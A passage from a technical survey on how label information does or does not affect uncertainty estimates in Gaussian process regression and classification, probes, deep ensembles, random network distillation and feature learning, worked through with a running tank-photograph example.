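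B-QBC's narrowness is partly an advantage when the problem is concept ambiguity. If two kernels predict the same label for an input but with different error bars, asking a person about that input could improve the system's estimate of the noise, but it wouldn't reveal which rule the person had in mind.

Uncertainty about relevance is closer to the tank problem, and both lines of work offer encouraging results on it. Hvarfner and colleagues added 21 irrelevant variables to a function of four. Their optimisation method, which combines SAL's disagreement with disagreement about where the maximum lies, soon gave short length scales to the four relevant variables and very long ones to the rest. A standard optimisation rule with the same prior never identified the relevant ones. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) observes that when the length scales are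 uncertain, BALD applied to the settings often chooses inputs that vary along a single axis. A photograph that differs from an earlier one only in its brightness is such an input, and its label would show whether brightness matters.

### Competing forms of kernel

Length scales adjust a kernel whose form is already fixed, but a prior can also cover the form. *gallifrey* (2025), a program for astronomical time series, puts a prior on kernels built by adding and multiplying simple ones, then estimates the posterior over these structures instead of choosing one.

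*Probabilistic Seasonality* (Saad and Walker, 2026) applies the same idea to economic statistics. Agencies remove the regular yearly pattern from figures such as retail sales so that the usual fall in January isn't mistaken for a recession. Saad and Walker build kernels from constant, linear, smoothly varying and periodic parts, and sample from the posterior over the combinations. They call the between-model part of the seasonal pattern's variance "model disagreement".

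The inputs in this problem are calendar months, which don't depend on the economy, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty about the seasonal pattern in spring 2020 would have been the same with or without a pandemic. Saad and Walker instead calculated how much their current estimate of the pattern was likely to change as later data arrived. For four of eight American series, this expected revision was above its historical 95th percentile in the month the COVID-19 shock arrived. Three months later it was above that level for all eight, with a median of about eight times normal. The agencies' standard method gives no such warning, and for some series its largest revisions came about three years after the shock.

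In simulated data whose true series always had a yearly cycle, the disagreement resolved as labels accumulated. With three years of monthly data, the posterior gave almost no probability to any periodic kernel. With six years, it detected the cycle in 81 percent of runs but often split the periodic movement among several competing structures, and the standard method estimated the pattern better than Saad and Walker's method at most horizons. With twelve years, Saad and Walker's method was better at ten of the twelve horizons.

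In *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by using only three kernels, which correspond to different degrees of roughness in the function, and weighting each by its marginal likelihood. The learner queries where the kernels' predictions differ most from their weighted combination. This method gave better predictive probabilities than B-QBC, QB-MGP, BALD and SAL on all seven test problems, and ran 8 to 27 times faster than SAL. However, it fits each kernel's length scales by maximum marginal likelihood, so uncertainty about which features matter can still be lost within a single kernel.

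On smooth functions, the weights often collapsed onto one of the three kernels within 10 to 20 queries. Zhang and colleagues explain that each new label multiplies the odds between two kernels, so small advantages compound. They regard this as successful model selection, which is probably right when the choice is between degrees of roughness.

### Concepts that no kernel in the prior expresses

A posterior over kernels can show competition only between the concepts that its kernels express. If none of the kernels fits the function, the disagreement between them may never end. On one of Hvarfner and colleagues' test functions, which behaves differently in different regions, the estimated settings drifted instead of converging. On a problem from cosmology, their method used queries to look for additive structure that the function did not have.

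A kernel missing from the prior can also hide an open question completely. Saad and Walker give an example in which the yearly cycle grows steadily over time. One description treats all the movement as seasonal. Another moves the cycle's average level into the trend and makes exactly the same predictions for every possible monthly series, so no data could separate the two. Their prior includes only the first description, so the posterior shows no disagreement between them. Saad and Walker adopt a convention to decide how much of the level counts as seasonal.

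The tank photographs with measured brightness show how this could mislead a system that did everything else right. Suppose the colleague meant brightness and gave the label 1 to every bright picture, whether its brightness was 0.9 or 1. Suppose also that there are 400 photographs instead of four, a hundred of each kind. The kernel on brightness predicts labels a tenth smaller for pictures a tenth less bright, but the colleague gave both the same label. That slight misfit barely mattered with four photographs, but with 400 it puts the odds at 250 to 1 in favour of make. The between-kernel variance at the new photograph falls from 1 to 0.02, so the system confidently gives the wrong answer without asking. A kernel that recorded only whether each picture was bright or dark would have kept the odds even.

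## Classification, where labels do affect the uncertainty

The tank examples so far have treated "Soviet" and "American" as the numbers 1 and −1, as if a photograph could also have the label 0.7. A classifier instead predicts the probability of each category. This breaks the assumption of Gaussian noise, so the labels can change the posterior variance even when the kernel is fixed. Unexpectedly, two labels that contradict each other leave less variance than two that agree.

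### A hidden function behind the labels

Gaussian process classification keeps the Gaussian process prior but puts it on a *latent function* f, which nobody observes directly. A *link function* converts f(x) into the probability p that the label at x is 1. The two usual choices are the logistic link,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

and the probit link, which uses the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Under both, a large positive f makes the label 1 almost certain, a large negative f makes −1 almost certain, and f = 0 gives even odds. The inputs where f is zero form the decision boundary.

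To condition on a label of 1, we multiply the prior density of f by p. The product of a bell curve and an S-shaped curve is not a bell curve. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) illustrates this with a single label of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 5. The label cuts away most of the negative half of the prior and leaves most of the positive half. The posterior is lopsided, with its peak near zero and much of its probability at larger values of f. This posterior has no simple formula, so in practice people approximate it.

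### Laplace's approximation

Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, use an approximation named after Laplace: find the peak of the posterior and fit a Gaussian with the same curvature there. Let **f** be the column of latent values at the training inputs. The logarithm of their posterior density is, up to a constant,

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | fᵢ) − ½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**

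With the logistic link, the slope of log P(y | f) is 1 − p for a label of 1 and −p for a label of −1, so the two labels pull f in opposite directions. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p) for both. The label therefore affects the curvature only indirectly, by helping to determine where the peak lies and so the value of p there.

Collect the values p(1 − p) at the peak in a diagonal matrix W. The approximate covariance of the latent values is then (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, and the variance at a new input is

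posterior variance ≈ k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k∗

This is the regression formula with W⁻¹ in place of σ²I. Each label acts like a measurement of f with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the noise variance is at least 4, and it increases as p for that training input moves closer to 0 or 1.

The labels therefore affect the approximate variance only through the fitted probabilities. This variance cannot exceed the prior variance or fall below that of a regression on the same inputs with noise variance 4. With a zero-mean prior, flipping every label leaves the approximate variance unchanged, because each p becomes 1 − p and the product p(1 − p) stays the same. The exact posterior variance is also unchanged, because the flip only swaps the names of the two classes.

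### Two labels at one input

Suppose the prior variance of f is 1 and two people label the same photograph. If they disagree, the peak is at f = 0, where p is one half and each label contributes 1/4 to the curvature. The variance is

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.667

If both give the label 1, the peak is where the prior's pull toward zero balances the two labels, which means f = 2(1 − p). The solution is f = 0.675 and p = 0.663. Each label now contributes 0.224, and the variance is

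1 / (1 + 2 × 0.224) = 0.691

Exact integration gives 0.698 for the conflicting labels and 0.717 for the agreeing ones, so the order is not an artefact of Laplace's method.

Conflicting labels lower the variance because they are more informative about f than matching labels. A pair of opposite labels is improbable if f is far from zero, so it constrains f to values near zero. Two labels of 1 are fairly probable at f = 1 and even more probable at f = 5, so they are evidence against low values of f but not against high ones. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) shows the same pattern in an illustration with 20 labelled points along a line, where the latent uncertainty is smallest at the decision boundary.

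The difference between 0.667 and 0.691 is too small to matter in practice, but it grows with the prior variance. With a prior variance of 25, Laplace's method gives a latent variance of 1.85 for conflicting labels and 6.83 for agreeing ones. A system that asked for help whenever the latent variance was high would then ask about the photograph on which both people agreed rather than the one they disputed.

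Whether conflicting or agreeing labels leave more uncertainty also depends on the scale. With the prior variance back at 1, the standard deviation of the probability p is 0.18 after conflicting labels and 0.17 after agreeing ones. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so the same uncertainty about f produces more uncertainty about p there.

Kuss and Rasmussen show that Laplace's method produces a Gaussian that is too close to zero and assigns too much probability to values of f with the wrong sign, which makes its predictions too cautious. They prefer expectation propagation, which repeatedly adjusts a Gaussian until its mean and variance at each training input match those implied by the actual labels. In a two-point example from Nickisch and Rasmussen, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior was 0.557 for Laplace's method and 0.118 for expectation propagation, the lowest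 possible for a Gaussian. Laplace's method can still predict classes well. When Williams and Barber used it to predict diabetes in 332 test cases, it made 68 errors, as many as a method that sampled the latent values instead of approximating their distribution.

Nickisch and Rasmussen also cover the shortcut of treating the labels as the numbers 1 and −1 and running ordinary regression. D'Angelo and Henning did this with the handwritten digits. The shortcut replaces W⁻¹ with σ²I in the formula above. If the noise level is fixed in advance, the variance again does not depend on the labels.

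### How much another label would reveal

A question is useful if the answer is likely to reveal something, and the latent variance alone does not measure that. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced the mutual information score under the name BALD and worked it out for Gaussian process classification. They begin with the expected drop in uncertainty about the function:

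entropy of f now − expected entropy of f after seeing the label at x

This is hard to compute because f has infinitely many values. But the label tells us as much about the function as the function would tell us about the label, so we can compute the score from the label's entropy, as in regression. Write h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) for the entropy of a label with probability p. Then

score = h(E[p]) − E[h(p)]

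where E is the average over the posterior at x. The first term is high when the overall prediction is close to even odds. The second is high when the possible functions themselves put the probability near one half, so that even someone who knew the right function could not predict the label. The score is large when each possible function is confident but they contradict one another.

In regression with constant noise, the score depended only on the variance. In classification both terms contain the posterior mean, and the mean depends on the labels. For the probit link, Houlsby and colleagues give an approximate formula in terms of the latent mean m and variance v, in bits:

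score ≈ h(Φ(m/√(v + 1))) − C exp(−m² / (2(v + C²))) / √(v + C²)

Here Φ is the probit link and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The formula is very accurate, but its inputs may not be. On a cancer dataset, the question chosen with Laplace's method offered on average about 42 percent less information than the best available question, compared with 7.5 percent less with expectation propagation.

A simpler approximation shows the two ingredients. If v is small, the probability varies around p with variance of roughly [p(1 − p)]²v. The curvature of h at p is −1/(p(1 − p)), and half the product of the two, with the sign reversed, gives

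score ≈ ½ · v · p(1 − p)

The factor v mostly reflects novelty, since it is large far from the training inputs and the labels change it only within the limits above. The labels have most of their influence through the factor p(1 − p), which measures closeness to the decision boundary.

The next table gives the score for the photograph with two labels. The scores come from numerical integration, using the logistic link and the mean and variance from Laplace's approximation. The last row is for a distant input whose latent value is uncorrelated with the photograph's.

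| | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of label 1 | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting labels | 0 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| Agreeing labels | 0.675 | 0.691 | 0.64 | 0.065 |
| Distant input | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.094 |

The conflicting labels now score higher than the agreeing ones because the prediction is closer to even odds, even though their latent variance is lower. The distant input scores highest because it has both even odds and the full prior variance.

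The score falls as conflicting labels accumulate. If 200 people label the photograph and split evenly, the latent variance falls to 0.02 and the score to about 0.002. The next label is still equally likely to be either class, but it would barely change the model's predictions. The entropy of the label remains at its maximum of 0.69. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner that selects points by this entropy can keep querying noisy points near the boundary.

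### Forty tank photographs

Neither ingredient is defined as concept ambiguity, but their product might still track it. We can test this with the tank photographs described by make, brightness and distance. Suppose the colleague labels ten of each of the four kinds, and make and brightness coincide in all forty. The new photograph is again a close-up of a Soviet tank under cloud. Its label is settled if the colleague's labels follow distance, but undecided if they follow make.

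The classifier has a linear kernel on all three features, a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a logistic link. There is still no training photograph that distinguishes make from brightness, and this adds 2 to the latent variance at the new photograph, whatever the labels and link function. Uncertainty about the weight on distance contributes the rest.

For comparison, the third row of figures is for a learner that assumes the colleague used exactly one feature. Houlsby and colleagues show how to restrict the score to the unknowns of interest and average over the others. Here the unknown of interest is which feature the colleague used, and the size of its weight is a nuisance parameter.

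| | Labels follow distance | Labels follow make |
|---|---|---|
| Three features: latent variance | 2.29 | 2.40 |
| Three features: score about the function | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| One-feature concepts: score about the concept | less than 0.00001 | 0.44 |

The score about the function doubles when the concept is undecided, a better result than a fixed kernel could give in regression. The latent variance barely changes, and all of the improvement comes through the mean. When the labels follow distance, the mean at the new photograph is 2.65, well on the "Soviet" side. When they follow make, the Soviet tank and the dark picture have opposite effects on the prediction, and the mean is zero.

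This makes the score a useful but ambiguous warning. The mean is also zero at inputs too far from the training data for the labels to be informative, and the variance is high there too. The score therefore can't show whether the uncertainty is between two specific rules or comes from having no rule to apply. The score about the concept can distinguish these cases, because it is practically zero once the feature is known, but someone must first list the possible features.

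### Gaussian process probes

A research team at Google DeepMind and Princeton applied Gaussian process classification to the related question of how sure we can be that a trained network represents a given concept. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each input. If a probe can distinguish rabbits from dogs, the network apparently represents the difference. But a probe that returns a probability of one half could mean either that the concept is fuzzy or that the probe was trained on too few examples.

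Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, separate these two cases. For each input, their probe gives a whole distribution over the probability p that the concept applies, and they report three summaries of it:

- *Judged probability* is the average of p.
- *Episteme* is the negative entropy of the distribution of p. It is high when the probe is confident about what p is.
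- *Alea* is the average of h(p), the second term of the mutual information score. It is high when the label would be unpredictable even to someone who knew p.

Their example is an olive. Only about 60 percent of people call an olive a fruit, because the word is fuzzy. Now show someone an olive in a martini glass, call it a "blicket", and ask whether an olive on a tree is a blicket too. They may also be about 60 percent sure, but this time because one example does not settle what the word means. The probe gave these results:

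| | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| An olive is a fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| An olive on a tree is a blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Episteme is much lower for the blicket, as it should be. The 91 percent probability is harder to defend, because "blicket" could easily mean something that belongs in a cocktail. Wang and colleagues call it irrational for a probe to give probabilities near 0 or 1 when its episteme is low.

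The blicket is an ambiguous concept, but the low episteme does not show that the probe has detected the competing meanings. With only one example, the episteme would have been the same if the olive in the glass had been labelled "not a blicket".

#### What the labels change

The method avoids Laplace's approximation by turning each label into numerical measurements. It uses two latent functions, one for evidence in favour of the concept and one for evidence against it, and the difference between them is the log-odds of p. A positive label is treated as a precise measurement of the first function and a noisy measurement of the second, and a negative label as the reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic images, the noise variance is 0.18 for the precise measurements and 2.40 for the noisy ones. The ordinary regression formulas apply to each function, so the labels affect the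 variance only by determining which measurements are precise.

For two labels on identical activations, the variance of the log-odds falls from 4.80 to 0.31 if the labels conflict and to 0.89 if they agree. Conflicting labels also reduce the variance more with the logistic link, but the difference is much smaller. Here, conflicting labels give one precise measurement of each function, while agreeing labels give two precise measurements of one function and none of the other.

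The labels affect the judged probability more visibly. In a demonstration with CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, a probe given one rabbit as a positive example assigned a new rabbit a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this to 0.6, and then adding another rabbit with a negative label lowered it to 0.37.

#### The 3D Shapes experiments

Wang and colleagues ran their controlled tests on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The images vary in floor, wall and object colour (ten each), size (eight values), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). The team grouped colours into warm and cool and sizes into small and large, then trained three image networks. One learned to predict shape, size and all three colours, another only shape and size, and the third only the colours.

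The probes needed as few as 10 labelled examples to find the colour concepts, about as many as ordinary linear probes. They found colour even in the network trained only on shape and size, presumably because colour is the only cue that separates an object from its background. The network trained only on colours did poorly on shape and size.

To make a concept fuzzy, the team randomly changed positive labels to negative, so that a warm-coloured object kept its positive label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They compared their method with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the labelled examples. At a probability of 0.5, the correct alea is 0.69. With eight or more examples, the ensemble still gave probabilities near 0 or 1 for individual images, and its alea was too low. The Gaussian process probe's probabilities clustered around 0.5 as its episteme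 rose, and its alea moved toward 0.69. When no labels were changed, its alea converged to zero.

This is good evidence that the probe can separate fuzziness from lack of evidence. Wang and colleagues tested whether the probe could detect lack of evidence by using novel inputs. They mixed 1,024 ordinary images with 1,024 images of random noise and used the latent variance to tell them apart. They repeated the test with photographs for ten pairs of categories, such as cats and dogs. The probe performed about as well as the best specialised method each time, but random noise is unfamiliar however the labels are interpreted.

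The same images could test concept ambiguity, with some warm-coloured cubes labelled positive, some cool-coloured spheres labelled negative, and a warm-coloured sphere as the query. Wang and colleagues did not try this. Their kernel is linear in the rescaled activations, so a direction that none of the examples cover keeps its prior variance whatever the labels are, as the difference between make and brightness does in the tank photographs.

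#### Later work

Later researchers have kept parts of the idea. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, observe that the direction a linear probe finds for a concept in a language model changes with the data and the training run, so they represent the concept by a Gaussian distribution over directions. This captures uncertainty about how the model encodes a concept that the researchers have already chosen. *Human-Interpretable Uncertainty Explanations for Point Cloud Registration* (2025) uses a Gaussian process classifier to attribute a system's uncertainty about how to align two 3D scans to noise, a poor initial position or too little overlap. The classifier uses BALD to choose which cases a person should label, and can defer when its variance is high. The concepts are listed in advance, as in the one-feature tank model, but they are causes of error, not rival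 meanings of the labels.

Other probes predict whether a language model's answer is right. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) trains them on about 7,000 answers marked correct or incorrect. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) models the activations with Bayesian regression for the same purpose, but finds that simpler non-Bayesian versions also clearly beat its baseline.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, compute uncertainty without using the class labels. They keep a trained network's weights fixed and replace its activation functions, the simple curves applied at each unit, with Gaussian processes. The measurements for each Gaussian process are values of the original curve at inputs stored from the training data, so the network's predictions stay exactly the same. The added variance grows as an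 input's activations move away from the stored ones. The class labels shaped the network during training, but once its weights are fixed, relabelling every training example would leave this variance unchanged.

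## Very wide neural networks and ensembles of them

Bergna and colleagues compute uncertainty from a single trained network. A more common method is the *deep ensemble*, which trains several networks on the same labelled data from different random starting weights and uses the variance of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. In the tank example, one network might classify the photographs by make and another by brightness, and their different predictions for a Soviet tank under cloud would show that the labels fit both rules. It is hard to calculate whether this happens in ordinary networks. For networks with infinitely many units in each layer, trained on squared error, the variance has an exact formula that doesn't include the labels.

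### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x)

Hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the input features, with weights wⱼ, and applies a nonlinear function φ, such as ReLU. The network's output is the sum of the hidden units' values, weighted by aⱼ. Before training, all the weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

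At any one input, the output is a sum of n independent random terms with mean zero, divided by √n. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The theorem also covers the outputs at several inputs together, so these become jointly Gaussian, and the random network becomes a Gaussian process. Its covariance is the *NNGP kernel*, short for neural network Gaussian process:

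κ(x, x′) = E[φ(w · x) φ(w · x′)]

Only products within the same unit contribute, because the output weights of different units are independent and their products average to zero.

For a deeper network, the same argument applies one layer at a time. The values entering a layer are Gaussian, with the previous layer's kernel as their covariance. Applying φ to the values for two inputs and averaging the product gives the next kernel, apart from constants for the sizes of the weights and biases. The architecture and these constants determine κ without any data.

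### Why training becomes linear

Gradient descent on squared error reduces ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² by moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the steps are very small, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes at any input x:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here Θ(x, x′) is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It is the dot product of two gradients of the output with respect to all the weights, one taken at x and the other at x′. It is large when a change of weights that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x.

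In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights move, which makes the equation hard to solve. In a very wide network, Θ barely changes. In the network above, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√n. There are about n weights, so shifting each of them by about 1/√n can change the output by 1. With 10,000 units, that is a shift of about 0.01 in weights whose typical starting size is 1. The slope of φ at each unit hardly changes, so the gradients hardly change. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, give the general version, in which the gradients stay bounded while the second derivatives shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training.

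With a constant Θ, the equation is linear. Let f₀ be the network's function before training, X the training inputs and y the column of labels. If training continues until the network fits the labels exactly, it ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + r (y − f₀(X)), where r = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

This has the same form as Matheron's rule, with f₀ as the random function.

### The variance of the ensemble

The members of the ensemble differ only in f₀, which is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel κ. Their average prediction is r y, because f₀ has mean zero. Each member deviates from that average by f₀(x) − r f₀(X), so

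ensemble variance = κ(x, x) − 2 r κ(X, x) + r κ(X, X) rᵀ

The labels y have dropped out. The remaining terms depend only on the inputs and the architecture, so a researcher could calculate the disagreement before anyone labelled the data.

In the example of the four tank photographs, suppose the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, and its output is scaled so that the prior variance is 1 for every photograph. The NNGP kernel between two photographs is 0.50 if they share two of the three features, 0.17 if they share one and 0 if they share none. The corresponding NTK values are 0.71, 0.04 and 0, and the NTK of a photograph with itself is 2. For the new close-up of a Soviet tank under cloud, r gives a weight of 0.386 to each of the two close-ups and −0.114 to each of the two distant photographs.

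| | Labels follow distance | Labels follow make |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Networks with a negative prediction | 10% | 50% |

The variance is the same whether or not the concept is settled. The last row does depend on the labels, so a system that counted votes for "Soviet" and "American" would detect a difference. But the labels affect the vote only by moving the average. An even split, like a high mutual information score in classification, can occur either because two rules compete or because there is no rule to apply.

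When the labels follow make, the networks' predictions at the new photograph form a single bell curve around zero. The networks don't divide into one group that uses make and another that uses brightness. Each network's deviation comes from its own random starting function, which training corrects at the four photographs but only partly elsewhere.

### How the ensemble differs from a Bayesian posterior

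The ensemble variance depends on two kernels. The NNGP kernel gives the covariance of the random functions before training, and the NTK determines how training changes them. A Gaussian process posterior uses one kernel for both purposes.

Bayesian inference over the weights of the same infinitely wide network uses κ alone. Its correction weights are κ(x, X) κ(X, X)⁻¹, which minimize the average squared error when predicting f₀(x) from f₀(X). Gradient descent uses r instead, so the ensemble variance is never lower than this posterior variance. For the new tank photograph, the posterior variance is 0.56 and the ensemble variance is 0.59.

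A second Bayesian model uses the NTK as its prior kernel. This amounts to replacing the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights and putting a Gaussian prior on the changes to all the weights. The NTK is the sum of κ, which comes from the last layer, and a contribution from the earlier layers, so the prior variance is larger. The posterior variance at the new photograph is 1.46. The ensemble's variance always lies between the posterior variances of the two Bayesian models, a result that Plenk and colleagues credit to He and colleagues.

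An ensemble is therefore not a set of samples from either posterior unless the two kernels are proportional. This difference hardly matters for detecting an undecided concept, because neither posterior variance depends on the labels.

### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) uses no labels, such as whether a photograph shows a Soviet tank. A *target* network has random weights that stay fixed, and a second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The score at a new input is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Training makes this difference small near the training inputs, and it tends to grow elsewhere. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the score to send agents towards unfamiliar situations.

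Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that this score measures the same quantity as ensemble variance in the infinite-width limit. The main step is short. Let u₀ be the predictor before training and g the target. The target's outputs g(X) serve as labels, so the trained predictor is u₀(x) + r (g(X) − u₀(X)). Subtracting g(x) and writing d = u₀ − g gives

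error at x = d(x) − r d(X)

An ensemble member deviates from the ensemble average by f₀(x) − r f₀(X), which is the same expression with f₀ in place of d. Because d is the difference between two independent random networks, its kernel is 2κ, so the expected squared error is exactly twice the ensemble variance.

In practice, RND usually trains one network with many outputs, called heads, each of which imitates its own random target. In the limit, the heads are statistically independent even though they share all their hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues use this independence to prove that, with K heads, half the average squared error has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. Both are noisy estimates of the variance in the formula, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), which is about 71 percent for an ensemble of five networks and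 6 percent for one of 513.

The proof assumes that the ensemble, the predictor and the target share an architecture and start from independent random weights, scaled so that the NTK stays constant. Training must use squared error, take infinitesimal steps on the whole dataset, and continue until it converges. The training inputs must also stay fixed, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning, where the agent's choices determine what it observes next.

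Zanger and colleagues make the score Bayesian by replacing the random target with a function built from the gradients of the predictor's earlier layers. This function has kernel Θ − κ, so the difference d has kernel Θ, and the variance of the error becomes the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its prior kernel. Adding the error of one head to a prediction of the mean gives a random sample from that posterior. They call it the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which is true of the second Bayesian model above but not of the one with kernel κ.

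Their experiments test the equivalence at finite width. They trained two-layer networks on 10 points in three dimensions, with labels from a simple formula, and compared an ensemble of 512 networks with an RND network of 512 heads at 5,000 test points. The average squared difference between the two scores fell sharply as the layers grew wider, for both the ordinary and Bayesian versions. This also supports the claim that the ensemble variance does not depend on the labels, because the ensemble was trained on them and RND was not. The test was small, with only ten points and one labelling, and the equivalence could fail on larger problems where the hidden layers change more during training.

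In an earlier paper, *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) computed the ensemble variance without labels in a different way. They trained one network to predict the NTK similarity between each training input and a query. Subtracting the trained network's prediction at the query from the prior variance there gives the ensemble variance, provided that the ensemble's starting functions also have the NTK as their kernel. The method was competitive with finite ensembles, and sometimes better, at recognising images from unfamiliar datasets and at guiding exploration in a video game. This suggests that practical ensembles gained no clear advantage from the labels on those two tasks.

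In the infinite-width limit, an ensemble's disagreement carries no more information about the labels than RND's novelty score does. Adding members makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

### Training on cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises the network for giving the correct class a low probability. If each label puts all its probability on one class, a network that classifies the training data correctly can keep lowering the loss by making its raw outputs, the *logits*, larger. The weights therefore never converge, and the NTK changes no matter how wide the network is.

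Plenk and colleagues prove that either of two common techniques keeps the NTK constant. One adds a penalty of ½β times the squared distance between the weights and their starting values. The other, label smoothing, gives every class some probability, for example 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. They tested both on four-layer networks trained to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits. With ordinary labels, the NTK diverged. With label smoothing, it changed noticeably and then settled. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it barely changed, even in fairly narrow networks.

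A constant kernel is not enough to keep the labels out of the variance here. As in Laplace's approximation, they enter through the fitted probability p at each training input. Plenk and colleagues approximate the spread of the ensemble by a Gaussian centred on the fitted solution. The variance keeps the form it had for squared error, but the correction weights become

r = Θ(x, X) (Θ(X, X) + βH⁻¹)⁻¹

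where H is a diagonal matrix of the values p(1 − p).

The effect is small for the tank photographs. With the same ReLU network and β = 0.1, the variance of the logit at the new photograph is 0.65 if the labels follow distance and 0.68 if they follow make. The average logit changes much more, from 1.84 to 0. About 1 percent of the networks would choose "American" if the labels follow distance, and half would if they follow make. As in Gaussian process classification, the labels affect the result almost entirely through the average prediction.

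### When the hidden layers learn from the labels

In the infinite-width limit, each hidden unit changes too little during training to learn to detect a particular feature. Networks of ordinary width do learn such features, and the labels determine which ones. The kernel that describes the trained network therefore depends on the labels, and so does any variance computed from it. Whether that variance reflects ambiguity between concepts depends on how the kernel changes.

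A well-studied case is a Bayesian network whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it never becomes wide relative to the data. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) describes how, in fully connected networks with one output, the NNGP kernel is multiplied by a single number at each layer, and these numbers depend on both the training inputs and the labels. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) finds that this kind of rescaling agrees very well with experiments on non-linear networks with one hidden layer.

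Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theory to deep non-linear networks. They approximate the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel, which leaves at most one unknown number per hidden layer for the data to determine. They tested the theory by sampling networks from the actual Bayesian posterior, including networks with 200 units per layer trained on handwritten digits. The theory predicted training and test errors well for networks with up to about ten hidden layers and about a thousand training examples. It became less accurate when the network was deep and the dataset was also large.

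With one number per layer, the labels have few ways to affect the variance. With one hidden layer, a single factor multiplies the whole kernel. Like the factor in the Student-t process, it scales all the variances together unless the noise level is fixed separately, and it can't give brightness more weight than make.

Baglioni and colleagues note that both the shape and the scale of the kernel can change in networks with several outputs and in convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch. In a convolutional network, the kernel compares patches of one image with patches of another, and the data determine a separate number for each pair of patches. Such a network could give the patches of sky more weight than the patches containing the tank.

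*Beyond NNGP* (2026) shows that labels can change the kernel even as the width goes to infinity, if the weight given to the data grows with the width. The most probable kernel then differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the labels are not all zero. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to this field, describes both the rescaling approach and one in which the entries of the kernel matrix can adapt separately. So the single scale factor depends on how the network and the data grow together, as well as on the architecture.

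#### A change of direction

Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, study gradient descent instead of Bayesian inference. They take a two-layer network in which the inputs are Gaussian and the labels depend on a single direction w∗, apart from noise. The first layer takes one large gradient step. They prove that when the number of input features is large, the kernel afterwards is approximately

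k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½ x, Γ^½ x′), with Γ = A I + B w∗w∗ᵀ

where k₀ is the kernel before the step. The new kernel stretches the input space along w∗ before measuring similarity, so two inputs that differ along w∗ move farther apart than two that differ equally in another direction. A larger step gives a larger B and a stronger stretch. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) lists the same kind of change, amplification in the direction of one feature, among the standard patterns of feature learning.

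This dependence on the labels is much richer than a scale factor, and it resembles the way a fitted kernel gives each feature its own relevance. But it doesn't help tell make from brightness in the tank example, because the network has to estimate w∗ from the data. For a given training set, the step moves every hidden unit along the same line, given by the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. That line points along distance if the labels follow distance, but equally along make and brightness if they follow make, because the two always coincide.

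With a linear kernel on the three features, a noise variance of 0.1, and a step that doubles the prior variance along the learned direction, the posterior variance at the new photograph is 2.02 for both sets of labels, the same as before the step. Nearly all of it comes from the difference between make and brightness. Neither set of labels points in that direction, so the step doesn't change the variance there. Four photographs are far from the conditions of the theorem, but the same reasoning applies to any number of them. If the labels never separate make from brightness, the step can't separate them either.

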